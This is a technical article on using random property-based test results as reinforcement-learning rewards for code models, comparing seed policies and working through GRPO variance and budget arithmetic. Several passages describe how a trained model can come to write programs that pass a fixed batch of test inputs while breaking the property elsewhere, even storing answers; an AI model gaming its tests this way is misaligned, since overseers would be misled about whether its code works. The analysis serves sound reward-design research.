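# Random test inputs as a reinforcement learning reward: fresh seeds, fixed seeds and the trade-off between noise and memorisation

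## Property-based tests, random seeds and rewards

A property-based test checks a program against a rule that every correct output must obey, using randomly generated inputs. The method spread from QuickCheck, a small library for the Haskell programming language described by Claessen and Hughes (2000), and most major languages now have an equivalent. Developers use such tests to find bugs, but the result can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, the number a training algorithm pushes a model to increase. Whoever sets up the training then has to choose between drawing new inputs each time a program is scored and reusing the same ones. New inputs make the reward noisy, because a slightly faulty program will pass on some draws and fail on others. Reused inputs give a steady reward, but a model can learn to write programs that pass on those inputs and break the rule on others.

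### A sorting function that fails on 1% of lists

Suppose a programmer has written a function that sorts lists of integers. In an ordinary unit test, the programmer writes down example inputs and works out the expected output for each, such as [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2]. In a property-based test, the programmer instead writes an executable property, and a harness runs the code on hundreds or thousands of random inputs and reports any counterexample (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, *Property-Based Testing in Practice*). For sorting, the property is that, for any input list, the output is in non-decreasing order and contains the same values as the input, each the same number of times.

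Properties are often easier to get right than expected outputs. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, give the example of prime factorisation. A language model that misses repeated factors may write code that returns [2, 3] for 12 and a test that expects the same output, so the code passes. Checking that the factors multiply to 12 exposes the mistake, and stating this property doesn't require factorising anything.

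Suppose the sorting function drops one copy of the largest value in a list when that value occurs more than once, and the generator, the code that draws the random lists, produces such a list 1% of the time. The function's failure rate, written ε, is then 1%. This rate depends on the generator as much as on the function. The original QuickCheck drew its integers from −20 to 20, so repeated values were common. A generator that drew from all 64-bit integers would hardly ever repeat a value, and the same function would have a failure rate close to zero.

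Claessen and Hughes left the tester to choose the distribution of inputs, and their paper includes an example of how this can go wrong. They tested insertion into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding the unordered ones. Short lists are far more likely to be in order by chance, so 81 of the 100 lists they kept had at most one element. More than twenty years later, Goldstein and colleagues interviewed developers at the trading firm Jane Street, who still reported trouble producing inputs that they trusted to exercise a property.

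The property can also let a fault through. The welcome page of Hypothesis, the property-based testing library for Python, shows a sorting test much like this one, but it compares the values of input and output as sets, which ignore repetition. The faulty function would pass that test on every list the generator drew.

The random draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random, and the seed is the number that starts it. Reusing a seed gives an identical sequence of draws, as *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains, so a seed such as 1234 identifies one particular batch of lists. But Hypothesis' *API Reference* promises the same inputs for the same seed only if nothing else varies, such as timing, hash randomisation (Python's habit of changing some internal orderings from run to run) or external state. The library also has a setting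 that derives the seed from the test's own code, and with that setting the inputs change after an update to Hypothesis, Python or the test. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* describes another problem, from simulation. If several parts of a program take numbers from one stream, a change in which branch the code follows changes how many numbers it uses, which shifts every later draw. Two candidate sorting functions that took random numbers from the test's stream could therefore receive different lists from the same seed. Drawing all the lists before running either function avoids this.

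Each run of the test on a program either passes or fails. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both try 100 inputs per run by default, and a single violation fails the run. The faulty sorting function passes when none of the 100 lists repeats its largest value, which happens with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on verdicts of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe. Earlier practice relied on a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs submitted code against tests.

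A training step starts from a prompt, say a request for a function that sorts a list of integers. The model samples several answers. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group; the code-generation experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) used groups of eight. The checker runs every program and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, then computes an advantage for each rollout:

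A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + δ)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the size of the group, std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

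Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four correct sorting functions, three that return the list unsorted, and the one with the 1% fault. If the faulty function passes, five rollouts have a reward of 1, and each gets an advantage of about +0.72. If it fails, its advantage is about −0.94, and the advantage of each correct function rises to about +0.94. The random draw of 100 lists therefore determines whether this step makes the faulty program more or less likely, and also changes how much credit the correct programs receive.

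*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes compilation and test results as deterministic checks, in contrast to scores from a learned model. That is a fair description of tests with a fixed list of examples, at least when the machine runs them consistently. But if the inputs change between evaluations, the same program can receive a reward of 1 in one evaluation and 0 in the next.

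If randomly drawn test inputs miss a fault, a wrong program can receive a reward of 1, which is a false positive. The draw cannot cause a false negative, a reward of 0 for a correct program, as long as the property is stated correctly. For example, a correct sorting function satisfies such a property on every list.

Gupta and Joshi divide checker errors into random ones, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic ones, whose probability depends on some feature of the answer. Errors from redrawn inputs fit neither category well, because they occur by chance but their probability varies greatly between programs. A function that is wrong on half of all lists will almost certainly fail a test on 100 of them, while one that is wrong on a single list in 10,000 will pass 99% of the time. When choosing seeds, it matters more whether an error repeats. Resampled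 errors are drawn anew at each evaluation and average out over many evaluations, while persistent errors recur whenever the same program does.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) makes this contrast for ordinary test suites, using a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A suite that passes a particular wrong program passes it on every rollout, which Zhang calls "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task".

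### Two kinds of flakiness

Testers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on unchanged code. Random inputs make the test of the faulty sorting function flaky. It fails when the inputs include a list that exposes the bug, and otherwise it wrongly passes.

Correct code can be flaky too, for unrelated reasons. Hypothesis' *Flaky failures* lists among the usual sources global state, files or databases that are not reset between inputs, thread scheduling and network timing. Time limits can also cause flakiness. Hypothesis allows 200 milliseconds per input by default, and a correct sorting function may exceed that on a machine busy with hundreds of other rollouts. (The library lifts the limit by default on automated build servers.) A program may also run out of memory because other programs on the machine are using it. These failures are false negatives, because the code is correct.

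Numerical tolerances can also make a reward noisy. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ slightly. Claessen and Hughes warned that addition in QuickCheck is associative for integers but not for floating-point numbers. Hypothesis' documentation includes a test that requires the two sums to agree to within 2, for numbers up to 10^100. Correct addition can violate this requirement, but the test almost always passes under plain random generation. As a reward, it would occasionally fail a correct program when the inputs drawn produced a large rounding error.

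How often correct code fails in practice depends on the tests. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared to train a model on repairs to real software projects by running the known-good repair for each task three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders. They dropped every task whose verdicts disagreed, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of such tasks. In SWE-Gym the main causes were the iteration order of sets, hash randomisation and time-zone conversion. The seed of a property-based test controls none of these. The true share of flaky tasks was probably higher, because a test that wrongly fails correct code 5% of the time still gives three identical verdicts about 86% of the time.

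Some tests reject correct code on every run, which makes them broken rather than flaky. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark are broken, some of them because their tests reject correct code.

Fixing the seed affects these problems differently. The faulty sorting function now receives the same 100 lists every time, so its result stops varying but is no more accurate. About 37% of seeds produce no revealing list, and with one of those the function always passes. Slow machines and memory shortages still cause correct programs to fail. A correct program is now either always or never tested on the numbers that trigger a tolerance failure, so an unlucky seed turns an occasional false negative into a permanent one. The remedy is a better tolerance. Replaying a failing input helps to tell the cases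 apart, because a real fault recurs and a timing failure usually does not. But a tolerance failure also recurs, and someone has to look at the property to recognise it as a mistake in the test.

### Three seed policies

Under a fixed seed, every evaluation of a task uses the same inputs from the first training step to the last. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) has a current example of the same arrangement: a language model writes a set of test inputs for each problem before training begins, and every later step reuses that set. (A model rather than a pseudorandom generator chooses the inputs there, and the reward comes from comparing the programs' outputs with each other, but the inputs are just as fixed.)

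With fresh seeds, each rollout gets its own new random test inputs. With a shared seed, which lies between fresh and fixed seeds, all rollouts in a group get the same inputs, and the next group gets new ones.

For the sorting function with the 1% fault and 100 lists per run, the policies work out as follows.

| Policy | When the inputs change | Two copies of the faulty function in one group | The faulty function over a long training run |
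|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Never | Always the same verdict | Passes every time (37% of seeds) or fails every time (63%) |
| Fresh seeds | At every evaluation | Different verdicts 46% of the time | Passes 37% of evaluations |
| Shared seed | With every new group | Always the same verdict | Passes in 37% of groups |

Sharing a single random draw across a group makes the comparison fairer, since GRPO rewards a rollout for outscoring the others in its group and identical programs should score the same. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied this idea for models that operate software tools, applying one schedule of random faults to a whole group. Suppose a grader wrongly fails each correct rollout with probability 10%, independently. In a group of eight correct rollouts, the rewards then differ 57% of the time. With exactly one wrong failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of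 −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35, although all eight are correct. If the group shares a single draw, either all eight fail or none does, and the advantages are zero.

A shared seed equalises only what the seed controls, so it doesn't correct for a machine that slows down halfway through a group. Two programs with different faults can still get different rewards by luck, if the shared lists reveal one fault and miss the other. Each training step also covers fewer distinct inputs, because it uses one batch per group instead of the one per rollout that fresh seeds would give. Nor does sharing guarantee lower variance in training. Sakib constructs a small example in which it makes the comparison between rewards less noisy but the resulting update noisier.

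With fresh or shared seeds, the faulty function earns an average reward of 0.37 over many steps and a correct one earns 1, so the average ranks them properly even though single verdicts often do not. The reward is a noisy measurement of behaviour over everything the generator can produce. A fixed seed makes the measurement exact but limits it to 100 lists. The faulty function fails every time if the seed is one of the 63% that reveal the fault, which is a cleaner signal than fresh seeds would give. With any of the other 37%, the faulty and the correct function earn the same reward however long training continues.

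The same goes for any other program that is right on those 100 lists and wrong elsewhere, even a table of 100 stored answers. This matters even if the model never sees the lists, because training makes any program that passes them more likely. Fresh inputs remove the reward for fitting one particular batch, but the verdicts are sometimes wrong. Fresh inputs also cannot catch faults on lists that the generator never draws.

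## Probability theory: what a fresh-seed reward measures

With fresh seeds, the faulty sorting function passes a run of 100 lists 37% of the time. The same calculation gives a pass probability for any program, which we can use to work out what a fresh-seed reward pushes a model towards and which faults it misses.

### The pass probability

Let ε be the program's failure rate, as before, and let n be the number of inputs in a run. A single random input satisfies the property with probability 1 − ε. If the generator draws the inputs independently and the program always gives the same output for the same input, these probabilities multiply, and the program passes the whole run with probability

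q = (1 − ε)^n

For small ε this is close to e^(−nε), so q depends almost entirely on nε, the average number of fault-revealing inputs per run. The formula assumes that inputs are independent, so a library that avoids repeating inputs, or favours ones that look likely to fail, will have a somewhat different q.

The verdict R is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its mean is q. Since R² equals R, the mean of R² is also q, and the variance of R is q − q², or q(1 − q).

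| Failure rate ε | Inputs per run n | Average revealing inputs nε | Pass probability q | Variance q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The variance peaks at 0.25 when q is one half, which for 100 inputs means a failure rate of about 0.7%. A longer run can therefore make the verdict noisier. For the 0.1% fault, going from 100 inputs to 500 nearly triples the variance, because the chance of catching the fault rises from 10% to 39%, which is closer to one half. The longer run is still the better test because it catches the fault more often. Low variance alone doesn't make a reward good, since a test with no inputs would pass every program and have zero variance.

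### Errors in one direction

A property is sound if every correct output satisfies it. With a sound property, a correct program has ε = 0 and therefore q = 1 for every n, so sampling adds noise only to the rewards of faulty programs.

A single failure proves that the program breaks the property, while a pass only makes a fault less likely. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and the other half have the fault that each list has a 1% chance of exposing. Of the programs that pass a run of 100 lists, 27% are faulty. With 500 lists, the figure drops to 0.7%.

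In GRPO, one-sided error also means that a correct program never receives a negative advantage, because its reward of 1 cannot be below the group's mean.

General models of reward noise allow errors in both directions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker two error probabilities for each prompt, one for a wrong answer receiving a 1 and one for a correct answer receiving a 0. With randomly drawn test inputs, a correct program never receives a 0, and the probability that a wrong program receives a 1 depends on the program.

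### The gradient of the average reward

Suppose that a model with weights θ writes program y with probability π(y), and that y passes with probability q(y). The model's average reward under fresh seeds is

U(θ) = Σ π(y) q(y)

with the sum running over all programs it might write. Training needs the gradient of U, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest. Nobody can compute the sum, so policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from samples. They draw a program, test it, and multiply the verdict R by ∇log π(y), the direction in weight space that makes this program more likely.

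The random seed adds no bias to the estimate. For a fixed program y, ∇log π(y) doesn't change with the seed and R averages to q(y), so their product averages to q(y)∇log π(y), the same value we would use if we knew the pass probability exactly. The noise makes single updates vary more but doesn't change their average direction. *Rate or Fate?* has the same result for a model that chooses among a few types of answer, where the expected update depends on the rewards only through the average for each type. The argument requires the program to be independent of the seed, so it would fail if the model could see or predict the inputs before writing its code.

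GRPO departs from this estimate by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Because each reward is included in the mean, the subtraction multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, but it doesn't change the update's direction. The division breaks the exact result, because the standard deviation depends on the same random verdicts as the rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that El Mansouri and colleagues also analyse, leaves out the division.

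A fixed list of inputs also gives an unbiased gradient. The verdict on each program is then a constant, 0 or 1, and the same argument works with that constant in place of q(y). Fixed inputs train the model to pass those particular 100 lists, while fresh inputs train it to pass 100 newly drawn lists.

With fresh seeds, a program's average reward depends only on its failure rate and rises smoothly as that rate falls. With 100 lists per run, the average is 0.13 for a program that fails on 2% of lists, 0.37 for 1%, 0.61 for 0.5%, and 1 for a correct program. Halving the failure rate increases the average reward even if the program is still wrong. With a fixed set of lists, the same improvement changes the reward only if it removes the last remaining failure in the set.

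A fixed list can also put two programs in the wrong order. If one program fails on 2% of lists and another fails on a different 0.5%, about 5% of seeds produce 100 lists that miss the first program's fault and reveal the second's (0.98^100 − 0.975^100 = 0.053). Fixing one of those seeds rewards the worse program and penalises the better one throughout training. Fresh seeds also reverse the order in about 5% of comparisons, but they produce the right order in 53%, so the better program earns a higher reward on average.

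In the model of El Mansouri and colleagues, noise only shrinks the gradient. The average noisy reward is a + (1 − a − b)s, where a is the false-positive rate, b is the false-negative rate and s is the probability of a correct answer. The constant a has no effect on the gradient, so noise multiplies the gradient by 1 − a − b. This would describe fresh seeds exactly if all faulty programs had the same pass probability. Because their pass probabilities differ, fresh seeds give partial credit to programs that are mostly right.

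The partial credit covers a limited range. With 100 inputs, q falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as the failure rate rises from 0.05% to 3%. Two programs that fail on 10% and 50% of lists both have an average reward of practically zero, so the reward barely favours the better one. The reward could instead be the share of inputs on which the program succeeds. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, does something similar on programming problems, where the reward depends on how many test cases a program passes. Such a reward would average 0.9 and 0.5 for the programs that fail on 10% and 50% of lists. But the program with the 1% fault would average 0.99, almost as much as a correct one, whereas it loses 63% of its reward under the all-or-nothing scheme.

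### Where the signal runs out

If ε is well below 1/n, the faulty program's average reward falls short of 1 by only about nε. For example, a program that fails on one list in 10,000 averages about 0.99 when the test draws 100 lists. If it is grouped with seven correct programs, all eight pass about 99% of the time, and the group provides no training signal. The faulty program is penalised only in the other 1% of groups, where it gets an advantage of −2.47, as does any lone failure among eight.

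For rarer faults, that wait can be longer than the whole training run. Suppose a task comes up 20 times with eight rollouts each, and all 160 programs fail on the same one list in a million. The tests draw 16,000 lists in total, so the chance that any of them triggers the fault is 1.6%.

Faults outside the generator's range are worse, because no amount of training reveals them. Suppose the generator draws integers from −20 to 20, as the original QuickCheck did. A model might write a counting sort with a table of 41 slots, one for each possible value. The program counts how often each value occurs and reads the values back in order. It sorts every list the generator can draw but crashes on the list [21]. Its failure rate on the generator's inputs is zero, so q = 1 however long the run. A new seed changes the lists but not the range their values come from. Even over a billion seeds, this program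 would earn the same average reward as a correct one, so the gradient would not move the model from one towards the other.

Some faults are triggered only by inputs that the generator can produce but almost never does. If it draws ten values from all 64-bit integers, the probability that the largest one repeats, and so exposes the faulty sorting function, is about 3 in 10^19. In a billion runs of 100 lists each, the chance of at least one failure is below one in 30 million. The remedy for both programs is a different generator, such as one that sometimes picks from a few small values and sometimes from the full 64-bit range.

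Correcting the rewards afterwards would not help. El Mansouri and colleagues propose estimating a checker's false-positive and false-negative rates and adjusting the updates to compensate, but their convergence results require the two rates to add up to less than 1. For a fault outside the generator's range, the false-positive rate alone is 1.

### The advantage gap between good and bad rollouts

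*Rate or Fate?* works out how checker errors affect the advantages in GRPO. Its model has two kinds of rollout, good and bad, with one error rate for each. The paper uses q for the mean reward, but q is already the pass probability of a faulty program here, so this section uses m for the mean reward and f for the share of rollouts that are faulty.

The central quantity is J, one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that favours wrong answers. It is also the difference between the average rewards of good and bad rollouts. Subtracting the mean leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into a difference in advantage:

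gap = J/σ, where σ = √(m(1 − m))

With random inputs and a sound property, there are no false negatives and the false-positive rate is q. Then J = 1 − q and m = 1 − f(1 − q).

Suppose that half the rollouts are correct and half have the 1% fault, so that q is 0.37. J is about 0.634, the mean reward is 0.683 and σ is 0.465. The average gap is 1.36. With a perfect check, J would be 1, σ would be 0.5 and the gap would be 2, so the noise removes about a third of it. The loss depends strongly on how many rollouts are faulty:

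| Share of rollouts that are faulty | Gap with a perfect check | Gap with q = 0.37 | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.28 | 38% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.36 | 68% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.60 | 78% |

Noise does the most damage on tasks the model usually gets wrong. If 90% of its programs are faulty, a perfect check passes only the correct 10%, which stand out sharply from the rest. The noisy check passes 43% of the programs, and about three quarters of those are faulty. As faulty programs become rare, the share of the gap that remains approaches √(1 − q), or 80% in this example.

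The formula uses the standard deviation of a very large group. In groups of eight, the standard deviation varies from group to group. Sometimes all eight verdicts are the same, and the group contributes nothing. With half the programs faulty, this happens in about 5% of groups with the noisy check and in less than 1% with a perfect one.

The assumption that all faulty programs share one error rate matters more. When faults differ, a program's average advantage is its pass probability minus the mean reward, divided by σ. Suppose the model occasionally writes a program with a 0.1% fault, while half of its other programs are still correct and half have the 1% fault. The program with the 0.1% fault passes 90% of its runs against a mean of 68%, so its average advantage is +0.48 and training makes it more common. *Rate or Fate?* compares this process to natural selection, in which types that do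 better than average become more common. The program with the 0.1% fault stops spreading only when the mean reward rises above 0.90.

The effect of noise on the end result depends on the kind of error. According to *Rate or Fate?*, if J is positive, update steps are small and there is no other pressure on the model, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero and noise only changes the speed. El Mansouri and colleagues add a KL penalty, a common term in the training objective that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. They prove that noise then lowers the success rate at which training settles.

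One-sided errors largely escape that second result. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for calculating the success rate after each round of training from the one before. Start with a model that is right half the time and give the penalty a weight of 1, which is very strong. If 37% of wrong answers pass and every correct answer does too, the success rate still climbs to practically 100%. If instead 37% of correct answers fail and no wrong answer passes, J is the same but the success rate settles at 78%. (With a weight of 0.1, this shortfall all but disappears.)

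The standard deviation, σ, explains the difference. If correct programs always pass, σ shrinks towards zero as the faulty programs disappear, so each remaining failure gets a larger negative advantage. False negatives keep σ well above zero even when every program is correct. In *Rate or Fate?*, this also affects the speed of learning. Over a long training run, the share of bad answers after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them. In the paper's own short runs, however, false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J.

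### Dividing by the standard deviation

The large advantages that help against rare faults can do harm when rewards differ mainly by luck. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem with a simple model. An answer's reward is its true quality plus random noise with variance τ², so the rewards for one prompt have a variance of about Var(quality) + τ². Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation scales this variance to 1, however much of it is noise. If eight answers are almost equally good and noise makes their rewards differ by a hundredth of a point, the division turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size.

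Within a single prompt, the division enlarges signal and noise by the same factor. The harm comes from combining prompts, because a prompt whose rewards barely differ would otherwise have little influence on the update, but the division makes it count as much as one whose answers differ in quality.

Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error. For a gradient estimated from K rollouts, the mean squared error is at least

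(1/K) × (noise variance / reward variance) × (average squared length of ∇log π)

The ratio in the middle is the share of the reward variance that is due to luck, so it can never exceed 1. The proof assumes that rewards are equally noisy for every rollout of a prompt. Fresh-seed verdicts break this assumption, because correct programs have no noise and faulty ones have a variance of q(1 − q). Averaging the noise variance over the group still gives a useful figure. With half the programs correct and half carrying the 1% fault, luck accounts for 54% of the reward variance. If the fault affects one list in 10,000 instead, luck accounts for 99.5%.

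Fresh seeds are better than that last figure suggests. When only one program in a group fails and gets an advantage of −2.47, it is a matter of luck which faulty program the test caught, but the program that failed really is faulty. A correct program that fails because the machine was slow gets the same −2.47. Large advantages for rare failures are therefore useful if the only errors come from sampling inputs, but harmful if correct code sometimes fails for other reasons. The two kinds of failure can't be told apart from the verdict alone.

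Sampling noise does produce useless updates when all the programs in a group are equally faulty. Suppose a model writes eight sorting functions in different ways, all with the 1% fault. None is better than the others, but with fresh seeds 97% of such groups contain both passes and fails, and GRPO favours whichever versions happened to get easy lists. These pushes cancel out on average but add scatter to the training. (A shared seed would prevent this.)

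Wang and colleagues recommend training only on the prompts whose rewards vary most because, they argue, variation usually means there is something to learn. When they sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward grew steadily with the variance. This part was still present in the group with almost no variance, though they judged that it carried hardly any useful signal there. With fresh seeds, however, this filter would keep the eight equally faulty functions, because their verdicts have a variance of 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when rewards are noisy, and in one of their tasks its advantage vanished once the environment was mostly random.

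Li and colleagues tested the effect of the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. A learned reward model provided the scores, which were continuous and noisy. Removing the division from GRPO raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard. But when they also rewarded the model for varied answers, removing the division lowered the Arena-Hard result from 69.7% to 68.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

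They repeated the comparison on competition mathematics, where an automatic checker gave each answer a 0 or a 1 and the same answer always got the same reward. Removing the division barely changed average first-attempt accuracy, which went from 23.4% to 23.5%. A fresh-seed verdict is binary like the mathematics reward and noisy like the reward model's score, and neither experiment tested that combination.

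## Variance arithmetic: how to spend a testing budget

A run of 100 lists misses the sorting function's 1% fault 37% of the time. A trainer with spare computing time could put more lists into each run, test each program several times and average the verdicts, or have the model write more programs. These options take different amounts of computing time and change the reward in different ways.

### Longer runs and averaged verdicts

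Averaging K independent verdicts on one program leaves its expected reward at q and divides the variance by K. With three runs of 100 lists each, the faulty function's expected reward is still 0.37, but the variance falls from 0.23 to 0.08. According to Jin and Branke (2005), evolutionary algorithms often handle noise the same way, approximating a candidate's expected fitness by averaging several random samples.

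If the function must pass all three runs, the expected reward changes because the verdicts are combined differently, even though the lists are the same. The function passes all three with probability q³ (about 5%), which is exactly the probability of passing one run of 300 lists. A third option is to accept the function if it passes any of the three runs.

| Expected reward | Correct | 0.1% fault | 1% fault | 2% fault |
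|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 lists | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Average of three runs | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| All three runs must pass | 1 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Any of three runs may pass | 1 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Requiring all three runs to pass is better for telling a correct program from one with the 1% fault. The expected rewards then differ by 0.95, compared with 0.63 under averaging, and the faulty program's reward has a lower variance (0.05 against 0.08). Averaging is better for telling a 1% fault from a 2% fault. The expected rewards differ by 0.23, about 0.7 standard deviations of the difference between two such scores. If all three runs must pass, both programs nearly always fail, so the expected rewards differ by only 0.05, or 0.2 standard deviations.

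The length of a run therefore determines which faulty programs earn partial credit. With 100 lists, these are programs with failure rates of 0.05–3%, and with 300 lists the range falls to about 0.02–1%. A trainer could start with short runs, while most programs fail often, and lengthen them as the programs improve.

GRPO sometimes gives a program the same advantage whether its reward averages the test runs or requires every run to pass. Suppose one program in a group of eight is faulty and fails one of its three runs, while the other seven programs pass all of theirs. The faulty program's reward is 0.67 if the runs are averaged and 0 if all must pass. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this difference, so the program gets an advantage of −2.47 in both cases. Without the division, averaging would penalise it only a third as much as requiring every run to pass.

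Splitting a run into parts can change the result if the test tolerates some failures, but not if a single failure fails the whole run. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two ways of flagging prompts on which a model rarely succeeds, both using 128 responses per prompt and a cut-off of about 10%. One pools all the responses into a single estimate, while the other divides them into four blocks of 32 and flags a prompt only if every block does. Pooling was more reproducible, with the overlap between the sets flagged in two independent evaluations higher by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that tolerates a few failures, for instance because of rounding errors, should likewise count them over the whole run.

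Averaging cannot remove errors that recur in every run. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), where a language model grades answers, averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. The paper attributes the diminishing returns to errors shared across evaluations on harder examples. Property-based tests have the same limitation. If the generator only produces values from −20 to 20, the counting sort with 41 slots passes every run, however many verdicts are averaged.

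### Rerunning until the test passes

Many software teams rerun a failed test and accept the code if the test then passes. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* describes a system that reruns a failed test three times: in the same process, in the same process with the clock moved forward, and on a different machine. If the test passes on unchanged code, the build counts as successful. Commits with a build that failed because of a flaky test fell from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 200. Rerunning makes sense for failures caused by timing, test order or leftover state, which are weak evidence about whether the new code is correct.

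With random inputs and a sound property, a failure proves that the program is wrong, and accepting a later pass ignores that proof. If each try uses new lists, the faulty sorting function passes at least one of three tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, or about 75%. With GitHub's schedule of one run and up to three reruns, this would rise to 84%. When half of a model's programs are correct and half have the 1% fault, rewarding any program that passes at least one of three tries makes 43% of the rewarded programs faulty, compared with 27% for a single run and 5% when all three runs must pass.

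Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of several coding agents ten times on 500 software repair tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% when any success in five attempts counted, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The real gap is smaller because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and repetition hardly affects either. Similarly, rerunning a property-based test matters most for programs with middling pass probabilities. A function that fails on 10% of lists almost never passes the test, even with three tries.

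Reruns can still correct for failures caused by slow machines and memory shortages if they replay the list that triggered the failure, since a real fault recurs. If the program passes the replay, the test can continue with the remaining lists. This check is unreliable for programs that make random choices of their own, because a real fault may not recur on the replay.

### How many verdicts per rollout

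A trainer might still want to average verdicts, perhaps to keep partial credit for programs that are mostly right. More verdicts per program make each reward more accurate but leave less of the budget for new programs. We can calculate the best balance from the variances and the share of the budget that each program and each verdict uses.

Let c_r be the cost of generating a rollout and c_v the cost of one verdict. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_r + m·c_v) rollouts with m verdicts each. Their rewards vary partly because the programs have different pass probabilities. Call the variance of those probabilities σ_b², for "between programs". Verdicts on the same program also vary by luck, and σ_w², for "within programs", is the average of q(1 − q) over the programs. Averaging m verdicts divides only the within-program part by m, so the mean reward of all N rollouts has variance (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/N.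 Substituting for N gives

variance = (c_r + m·c_v)(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / B

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on m. The term m·c_v·σ_b² grows with m because extra verdicts leave money for fewer rollouts. The term c_r·σ_w²/m shrinks because each reward contains less luck. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √((c_r × σ_w²) / (c_v × σ_b²))

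As an example, suppose half the programs are correct and half have the 1% fault, so that σ_w² is 0.116 and σ_b² is 0.100. *DUET* (2026), a method for dividing up a training budget, treats rollout generation as the largest use of compute in a training step, so suppose also that a rollout takes as much compute as 20 runs of 100 lists. The formula then gives m = √(20 × 1.155), or 4.8. The table is for a budget that covers 100 rollouts with one verdict each.

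| Verdicts per rollout | Rollouts within the budget | Variance of the mean reward, relative to one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 95 | 77% |
| 5 | 84 | 68% |
| 10 | 70 | 74% |
| 20 | 52 | 94% |

Using five verdicts instead of one cuts the variance by about a third, and any number from three to eight is nearly as good. If a verdict takes as much compute as a rollout, which may happen when testing requires building a large software project, one verdict per rollout (m = 1) is best.

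Survey designers face the same trade-off when they choose how many people to interview in each village. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, use an equivalent formula, in which the cost of visiting a village replaces the compute for a rollout and the cost of an interview replaces the compute for a verdict. They also found that the exact number of interviews per village matters little. Surveys in Ethiopia and Haiti interviewed more than twice the best number of women per village, which widened their confidence intervals by only 9% and 11%. A trainer can therefore use rough estimates of compute and variance.

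The formula assumes that verdicts on a program are independent, that every verdict uses the same amount of the testing budget, and that the rewards are averages. The m it gives minimises the variance of the mean reward, but training depends on the variance of the gradient. For a policy gradient that subtracts the mean reward, the same m is approximately right if the length of ∇log π is nearly unrelated to a program's reward. This reasoning fails if the policy gradient also divides by the group's standard deviation.

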